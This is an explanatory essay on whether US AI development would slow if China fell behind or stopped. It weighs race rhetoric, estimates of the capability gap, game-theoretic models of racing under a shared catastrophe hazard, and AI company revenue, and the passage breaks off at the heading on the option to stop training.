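# Would AI development slow if the rival fell behind or stopped?

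## The AI race and the rival it refers to

The "AI race" is the contest to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The best-known rivals are the United States and China, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also compete to build frontier models, the most capable models that exist at a given time. Governments and companies often defend fast development by arguing that a rival will pull ahead if they slow down. This is race framing, which means justifying the speed of AI development by what a rival would otherwise do or gain.

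Companies can cite a rival to justify building AI quickly even if the rival isn't why they do it. If American companies build fast because Chinese companies do, they would slow down if China dropped out, and policies that hold China back would also allow more time for safety work. But if they build fast to earn revenue, meet investors' expectations, or beat other American companies, losing the Chinese rival would remove one argument for speed and leave the pace roughly the same.

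A rival that began as an excuse for AI development could become a cause of it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect that without a race-based industrial policy, ordinary competition would continue and development "would not stall", though developers would take more time to test their systems. They also think that calling AI development a race can make it one, since each country's investment looks like a threat to the other and prompts it to invest more.

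### Who the rival is

In Washington, the rival is China. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and opened it by declaring a race for global dominance in AI.

For Beijing, the rival is the United States, but it is not clear that the two governments have the same goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) described Chinese policymakers as uninterested in racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at most intellectual work. They want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. By Chan's account, however, American restrictions on Huawei and then on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools pushed Beijing to seek self-sufficiency, so in chips a rival's actions did change the pace. Chinese laboratories also watch American ones closely. According to AI Under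 Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another firm's stronger model. One reported reason was that copying might close the gap with the Americans but was unlikely to let ByteDance overtake them.

A company's rival is usually another company, often in the same country. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model took third place on one widely used ranking, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. If every Chinese laboratory had closed in July, OpenAI would still have faced three American competitors releasing models within weeks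 of one another.

### How China entered the argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, traces the American version of the argument to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors move ahead.

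Defence suppliers and a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, took up the theme. In 2021 the commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared that November, parts of the administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. If so, a rival a few months behind would be an emergency. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this proposal as a sign of how far the race narrative had spread.

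Companies meanwhile used China to argue for the policies they wanted. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians in 2024 that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited it to support data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules.

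Biden's officials cited China as the reason to withhold American chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and officials under Trump cited China as the reason to export them, so that other countries would build on American technology. Since both sides gave the same reason for opposite policies, other interests probably influenced the choice too.

Still, many who hold the view are sincere. Transformer grants that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race to AGI, count being overtaken by a rival as one of the race's real dangers. Some companies have also accepted financial costs. Anthropic's measures against distillation by Chinese firms might cost it about 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the measures also protect Anthropic's products from cheaper imitations, so it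 is hard to separate conviction from self-interest. Sincerity also doesn't show what drives the pace of development, because an executive can sincerely fear China and still run a company that would train its next model even if China had no AI industry.

### Falling behind, stopping, and seeming to stop

People who ask what would happen "without China" may mean any of three events, and each would give the US government or an American company different reasons to slow down.

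A rival falls behind when it keeps developing AI but the gap to the leader grows. Something like this may have begun in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms in other Asian countries, though Zhipu was still building models. It is unclear whether a wider gap would make anyone feel more secure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a larger lead is always better. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, would slow it only as much as the American lead allows.

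A rival has stopped when it is no longer advancing its most capable models, whether or not anyone else can confirm it. Companies have come closest to stopping, but only briefly. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

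Officials and executives can respond only to what they think a rival is doing. Altman's 2017 "Manhattan Project" claim shows how someone can use an unconfirmed report of a hidden programme to support a request for money. It is just as easy to overlook a real programme. Leading American companies keep finished models in-house for months, so a lack of releases proves little. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there. If China stopped, American officials might suspect for a long time that it had not.

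Beliefs about the gap can also differ from measurements of it. Qian describes a "but China" bundle, in which people treat China's strength in electricity, talent, data or popular free models as if it were strength at the frontier. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power does not make up for missing chips. Someone who worries about the whole bundle could feel no safer even if Chinese models fell a year behind.

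### What would count as slowing

"Slow" is just as ambiguous. It might mean that laboratories put less compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) into research. Parrack uses "pacing" in roughly this sense, to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute, while customers continue to use existing models. "Slow" might also mean that laboratories release models later. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, does not count delayed releases as pacing, because capability keeps growing inside the laboratory before release.

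Lower spending is another possible sign of a slowdown. Chan put the combined 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, compared with about $53 billion over three years at Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies. A fall in the American figure would be easy to see, but it could just as well reflect weak demand for AI services as a decision to proceed carefully.

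The last meaning of slowing is slower growth in what the models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Slower growth in this score would be slowing in the strictest sense, and it is the hardest kind to cause by cutting inputs. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relation held for cuts, a laboratory that halved its research compute would keep about 70% of its research speed.

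### How far behind China is

The usual estimate in late 2026 is that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months. This is an average from Epoch AI, which takes the best Chinese model's score on each day since 2023 and finds the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has ranged from four months to 14, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4.

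Seven months is therefore an average over several years, and the model data behind it run only to December 2025. More recent estimates are similar. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both put the gap at six to seven months in late 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found the same lag on cybersecurity tasks for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download and run.

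The true gap may be larger because Epoch dates each model by its public release, and American laboratories often hold back their strongest models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though the figure is its author's own estimate. China's position also depends on the savings it makes by following a leader, so the lag understates how far behind China would be on its own.

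Other measures make the gap look tiny. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that it had "effectively closed". According to The Next Web (2026), the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Expressing the difference as 2.7% means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Users may barely notice that difference, even if the Chinese model is only doing what American models did half a year earlier.

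Earlier estimates come from several kinds of evidence. Hampton (2025) reported experts' judgements in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, ten days before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and alarmed American investors. The security-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) made an assessment that spring. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared downloadable Chinese models with closed frontier models.

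| Period | Estimated Chinese lag | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 14 months | Epoch AI, capabilities index |
| January 2025, before R1 | As little as 18 months | Hampton, experts' judgement |
| May 2025 | 3–6 months | Recorded Future, analysts' assessment |
| Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | NDTV, UK institute's tests |
| July 2026 | 4–7 months | NDTV, UK institute's tests |
| October 2026 | 3–6 months | Hindustan Times, researchers' estimates |
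| Autumn 2026 | 6–7 months, plus about 2 for unreleased models | ChinaTalk, Epoch's measure and own estimate |
| Late November 2026 | Possibly 9 months | Tom's Hardware, projection |

The steepest fall in the table, from 18 months to between three and six, happened over four months in early 2025. Much of it was probably experts correcting their estimates, which had put China further behind than test scores suggested. The gap Epoch measured from those scores had never exceeded 14 months. R1 therefore changed Americans' beliefs about the gap more than the gap itself, so early 2025 is a useful period for checking whether American behaviour followed the perceived lead.

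### Why the compute figures disagree

Compute is the larger American advantage. Published estimates of the ratio of American compute to the rival's range from about 3.5 to 50, mostly because authors count different things.

Parrack's main figure, about 9 to 1, compares the total AI compute of the two countries. For a single leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart, he gives about 3.5 to 1. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the ratio between the top American laboratories and the Chinese ones at about 16 to 1, even after adding the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours repeats the 16 to 1 figure as if it compared the two countries. 80,000 Hours also gives the highest ratio, 50 to 1, for the AI compute that each country makes. The gap is much wider in manufacturing than in ownership because China relies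 largely on American chips that it buys, smuggles or rents.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a compute ratio of only five to one, along with public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Even so, it expected China to trail by just three to six months, partly because both countries split their chips among many companies and use some for purposes other than AI. That division affects any estimate of China's lag based on compute. IFP estimates that its 16-to-1 ratio alone should put China about 13 months behind. This is roughly double the lag that Epoch measures, and IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation.

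## How models separate the rival's effect from other causes of speed

Spending, release dates and test scores show how fast AI is advancing, but not why. Estimating how much of that speed depends on a rival requires a model of what a developer would do alone. Mathematicians and economists have built several models that can be used for this, and the results depend heavily on what the modelers assume would motivate a developer without a rival.

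### Richardson's arms-race equation

The oldest of these models comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of the two world wars. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write his equation for one of two hostile countries as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's arms spending, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The reaction term is ky, where k measures how strongly the country reacts to each unit of the rival's spending. The number a measures how strongly cost restrains spending, and this restraint grows as the country spends more. The autonomous term, g, is the upward pressure on spending that remains even if the rival spends nothing. The rival has an equation of the same form.

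To apply this to AI, let x be the effort a developer puts into frontier research each year, y the rival's effort, and g the push from revenue, investors' expectations and scientific momentum. The developer's effort stops changing when the drag on it, ax, equals the push from the rival, ky, plus g. If the rival stops, y falls to zero and the developer's effort settles at g/a.

Two imaginary pairs of developers both have a = 1. The two developers in each pair are identical, so they settle at the same level of effort as each other.

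| | Strong reaction | Weak reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction, k | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Autonomous term, g | 50 | 90 |
| Effort with an active rival | 100 | 100 |
| Effort if the rival halves its own and holds it there | 75 | 95 |
| Effort if the rival stops | 50 | 90 |

All four developers have an effort level of 100, but the rival accounts for half of that effort in one pair and a tenth in the other. An observer who sees only the present level of effort can't tell these pairs apart. A huge AI budget is therefore not evidence for or against a rival driving it.

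Changes in effort are more informative than levels. If the rival's effort drops for a reason that affects only the rival, the strongly reacting developer cuts back visibly, while the other barely changes its effort. If time is measured in years, a developer with a = 1 takes about eight months to get halfway to its new level. It matters that the cause affects only the rival, because a shared cause such as cheaper chips leads both sides to do more research even if neither is reacting to the other.

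Delay can also reveal a reaction to the rival. Faria and Martynyuk model countries that respond to old information, because gathering intelligence, political debate and building factories all take time. Without delay, the pair settles as long as the product of the two drags exceeds the product of the two reactions. Adding a delay can make such a pair swing between too much effort and too little. For the examples in the table, their formula shows that the pair still settles with a delay of up to about 1.05 years when k = 0.5 and 1.43 years when k = 0.1.

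Most AI developers have more than one rival, and the number of rivals changes the result. Suppose three identical companies each react to both of the others with k = 0.25, and g is 50. All three settle at 100. If one stops, the other two slow to about 67, and a company falls to 50 only if it loses both rivals. An American laboratory that lost only its Chinese competitors would be like one of the two remaining companies, because it would still have American rivals.

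The equation does not cleanly separate the rival's effect from other causes, because Richardson used g for hostility between the countries, which is hardly independent of the rival. A government that still distrusts a rival that has stopped would keep a high g, and its spending would stay high even though the rival was the original reason for it. A developer that wrongly believes its rival is still working at full effort will also continue at 100.

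### Why a secure leader might relax

Richardson's k is a fixed number, so in his model a developer reacts as strongly from far ahead as from just behind. Economists who study patent races let the reaction depend on the gap. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this work to Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), who modelled firms that watch and respond to each other's progress. These economists studied preemption (a leader shutting others out early), leapfrogging, and followers who become discouraged.

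Suppose the first firm to finish gets the whole patent and each firm pays for its research as it goes. A firm that falls far enough behind will cut its effort or quit, because its chance of winning no longer justifies the cost of catching up. The leader then doesn't have to work as fast to keep the follower out, so it can save money by slowing to the pace it would have chosen alone. On this account, both firms work hardest when they are level.

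A leader slows down only if its lead is secure, so it has to keep up its pace if the follower could jump ahead with one discovery. AI followers are less likely to give up because they can keep up cheaply through distillation and a laboratory in second place still has customers. Even a leader with a secure lead slows only to the pace it would choose without a rival, which corresponds to g/a in Richardson's equation. That pace could be fast for a company that profits from each better model. The long rivalry between Intel and AMD in processors may offer evidence.

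### Racing under a shared hazard

Unlike a patent race, the race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can end in a catastrophe that ruins the winner along with the loser. At every moment, each of the two firms chooses a speed from zero to one. A firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's, so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing.

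A safety threshold represents progress in alignment research and society's preparedness. It rises at a fixed speed s, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

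Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at top speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level keep to the safety threshold. They look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing its own conduct alone. Which patterns qualify depends on the hazard:

- Below (1 − s)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing by two level firms is not.
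- Between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − s)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Each cutoff is a gain in profit growth. The factor 1 − s is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. Multiplying it by α − β gives the extra profit growth when both firms race, and multiplying it by α gives the extra growth when one firm speeds up and the other's path stays the same. Because the hazard in their model rises as the firms move further beyond the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an average, the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

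In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one worked case, a leader with a small lead is at the threshold while its rival races regardless. If the leader slows until the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down gives the leader a safe interval, but that interval ends when the rival catches up, and the leader loses its lead.

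China is usually estimated to trail the leader by about seven months of full-speed progress. If safety advances at half the top speed and the leader slows to match it, a follower at full speed closes the gap by half a month every month. The leader then has 14 months of safe development before the follower catches up. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the follower can keep up full speed without the leader's latest models to learn from.

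Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see each other's models only after deployment. A firm can then speed up unnoticed and, by the time its rival finds out, have a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − s. With a six-month lag and s = 0.5, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the hazard is moderate, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Given how long American laboratories hold back finished models, pacing might not last between them even if it is an equilibrium in theory.

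### What changes when the rival stops

Both firms remain active throughout Fudenberg and Koh's model. A simpler example, which is not in their paper, isolates the effect of a rival that stops. Two firms start at the safety threshold. The hazard is constant above the threshold and zero below it. Each firm either races forever or keeps to the threshold forever. Let α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and s = 0.5, with a discount rate of 0.4 a year.

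If the rival races, its models pass the threshold whatever the firm does. If the firm slowed down alone, it would give up profit without reducing the hazard, so it races no matter how high the hazard is.

If the rival has stopped, the firm alone decides whether anyone crosses the threshold. Racing makes the firm's profit grow faster by (1 − s)α, which is 0.30 a year, but exposes the firm to the hazard. The firm still races if the hazard is below 0.30.

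If the two firms can make a binding agreement to race or pace together, each gains less from speed, because the other's progress reduces its profit. Racing together adds only (1 − s)(α − β), or 0.10 a year, so both firms prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds 0.10.

| Hazard per year | Rival races | Rival has stopped | Both can bind each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Race | Race | Race |
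| 0.10 to 0.30 | Race | Race | Pace |
| Above 0.30 | Race | Pace | Pace |

Only the last row shows the firm slowing down when its rival stops. A hazard of 0.30 a year means a 26% chance of catastrophe within a year, so the firm would slow down after losing its rival only if it believed the danger was extreme. At hazards between 0.10 and 0.30, the firm would sign an agreement to slow down but would not slow down if its rival vanished.

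Because of how the profits compare, an executive could truthfully say that the company would slow down if its competitors did, and the company could still speed ahead after they dropped out. At a hazard of 0.25, mutual racing is worth 2.2 times the firm's initial annual profit and mutual pacing is worth 3.3 times. If the rival stops, pacing is worth 10 times that profit and racing 20 times, since no competitor is eroding the gains.

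The discount rate affects the values but not these cutoffs. The figures for α, β and s are invented, and a different α would change the result a lot. In a market where each advance in capability brings in less money, a firm would slow down at a much lower hazard if its rival stopped.

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, reaches a related result with fewer assumptions about profit. In its model, two firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good, so a rival can affect only how far a firm goes, not how fast. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would take it if that firm always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop.

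The distance between those two points is the most that competition can add. It is zero if a firm's proportional gain from its own progress doesn't depend on how advanced its rival is, as with the profit formula exp(αA − βB). With that formula and a steadily rising hazard, two firms that can each see whether the other has stopped would halt at the same point as a monopolist.

The rival matters more when the firms can't see or trust each other. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster arrives. The same can happen if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. By this account, a rival that stopped but could not prove it would have much the same effect as one still racing.

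### How much of the speed Gan attributes to the contest

None of these models estimates how much the rival contributes to the speed of actual AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts an illustrative estimate. In the paper's model, three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable.

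In Gan's model, the three companies have two reasons to go faster than they would jointly choose. The first is that they compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it. In the main calibration, a one-year head start over two evenly matched competitors raises that chance from 33% to 55%. The second is a hazard externality, meaning that a catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds.

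A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces hazard enough to justify the wait. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the month must reduce cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which equals the monthly discount rate. The externality triples this threshold to 0.75 points, and the contest raises it to about 8.3. Racing companies therefore reject many delays that would make them all better off.

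| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no contest | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

When Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point drop that a common rule would produce. When Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the drop. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including its better chance at the prize.

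The contest's share also depends on the assumed danger. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the share is 69% if the contest is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

These percentages are shares of risk, not time. In months, the contest accounts for 37 of the 51 months between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, or a little over 70%. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies a takeoff of about 37 months without the externality, so the contest accounts for about 32 months, or 63%, if it is removed second. The order therefore makes less difference to the shares of time than to the shares of risk.

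Gan models three companies in one country, with no Chinese rival, so the result is limited evidence about China. The closest case to a rival stopping is the one with two companies, where takeoff takes about 28 months instead of 18. This assumes that total danger stays the same when a company leaves, so that each survivor counts half of the danger it adds instead of a third. Gan also considers a version in which each company's research carries a fixed amount of danger. The survivors would slow down less in that version, because two companies would require a hazard reduction of about 7.5 percentage points to accept a month's delay, instead of 5.0, which is much closer to the 8.3 that three companies require.

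A more serious problem is how Gan measures the contest's strength. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough to produce that share. Discounting and the externality can explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder would include the effect of any other motive for speed, most obviously revenue, which Gan leaves out of the companies' payoff.

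The omission is clear when the formula is applied to a single company with no competitors. Under the formula, that company would choose the common rule's pace, spending 0.06% of its compute on capability research and taking 69 months. No real AI company would plausibly go that slowly while better models brought in more customers. In Richardson's terms, Gan sets g close to zero and then estimates k, which makes a large k almost unavoidable.

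The contest also matters in this model only if the assumed danger is high. As the assumed chance of catastrophe falls to 20% and then 15%, the share of the gap that closes when the contest is removed first drops to 58% and then 35%. The share reaches zero at a chance of about 11.8%, because discounting and the externality are then enough to make companies spend half their compute on research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%. The comparison is loose, because those surveys don't cover a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous. Still, executives who held the researchers' view would race in this model even without a prize for coming first.

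Gan's result on unilateral restraint depends less on the choice of label. If one company cuts its research to the common rule's level, its two competitors cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A pledge that doesn't limit research shares, such as the White House accord of September 2026, doesn't change the incentive to race.

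Two companion papers examine a single laboratory, but neither shows what a laboratory without a rival would choose. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator sets the laboratory's rule, and the rival appears only as a 12-month limit on how late each advance may come. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds customers, again as something for a regulator to weigh.

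Even so, the companion papers suggest how strong the missing motive could be. In the first, one cautious policy has the laboratory spend an initial period entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years, and all of it over two years. A company that had to justify itself to investors within two years would find that policy close to impossible, whether or not it had a rival. In the other companion paper, delay similarly makes customers wait longer, both for better models and for the computers that become available to them once research finishes.

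### How people behave when ahead or behind

All of these results assume that firms calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people into a simplified race. They recruited 471 participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company developing a technology. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

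In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. If the opponent played Safe, a player earned 2.4 units for Unsafe and 1 for Safe; if the opponent played Unsafe, the payoffs were 2 and 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 units. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

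The data didn't support the researchers' main preregistered predictions. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did differ from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, people played Unsafe more often at the higher risks, but the effect sizes and regression estimates indicate that they played it less often.

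The findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When a player had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the same round raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80%. The estimate was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

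Being ahead or behind had a less consistent effect than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared, and the paper's coefficients add up to a slightly higher chance of choosing Unsafe for players further ahead. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that leaders race less when they are comfortably ahead, but mainly for leaders who were already being careful.

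If the pattern carried over to AI, a widening gap could make the leader take more care and the follower take more risks to catch up. But the players were online volunteers in a game of about nine rounds, and each risk endangered only the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

The experiment also can't show how people would choose without a rival, because every player had one. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than Safe in each round whatever the opponent did, so some people would probably have chosen it even without an opponent. The experiment would have needed a group playing alone to measure how many.

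## Revenue and the choice to keep training new models

If their Chinese rivals disappeared, AI companies would still have customers who pay more for better models. That gives the companies a reason to train the next model and the money to do it. In Richardson's terms, revenue is part of g, the push that remains when the rival's effort is zero. But a company can also earn money from the models it already has, so high revenue doesn't by itself explain why it keeps training new ones.

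### What customers pay

Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The figure comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing.

OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the company ended September with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, cites unnamed people who put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. One of them said this was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported almost $70 billion in late September, also citing unnamed sources.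 Friar's statement suggests that figure was much too high, unless Mills's sources were using a different measure.

| Company | Measure | Amount | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of September 2026 | $71 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Chief financial officer |
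| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, so the revenue gap between them is approximate. Calculating a run rate also means assuming that customers will keep spending as they have recently. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could cut their spending at any time.

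Little of this money seems to come from governments. The run rates don't separate government customers, but the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, and the full value of its Pentagon contract would be 0.6% of that. The government share could be higher, because this leaves out civilian agencies and sales through contractors. Anthropic's growth didn't depend on the Pentagon, though. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in early 2026, following a dispute over military uses of its Claude models.

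### How better models bring in money

Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In a year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* adds that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If a rival laboratory in Hangzhou closed, that would give a bank that uses Claude to write software no reason to cancel.

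OpenAI's recent sales suggest that customers respond to better models. Its revenue surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then barely grew over the next two months. People familiar with the company told the Journal that the weak debut of its next model, GPT-6.2, was a large part of the reason.

Anthropic had a similar setback when its quarterly revenue growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the slowdown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other possible causes are OpenAI's aggressive price cuts and a summer dip in AI use, which some observers think occurs.

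These cases don't show how much customers would pay for better models if there were only one supplier. Customers were choosing between American companies, and some of the work OpenAI gained with GPT-6 would probably have gone to Anthropic otherwise. A company without competitors couldn't gain customers that way, so it would profit from a better model only if people used AI for more work, paid a higher price or cost less to serve.

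Anthropic now earns enough to pay for nearly all its research. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive compute rented at short notice and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

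OpenAI's sales don't yet cover the cost of developing its next model, but they help persuade investors to fund the research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites press reports of a $10.9 billion operating loss on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter.

### The option to stop training

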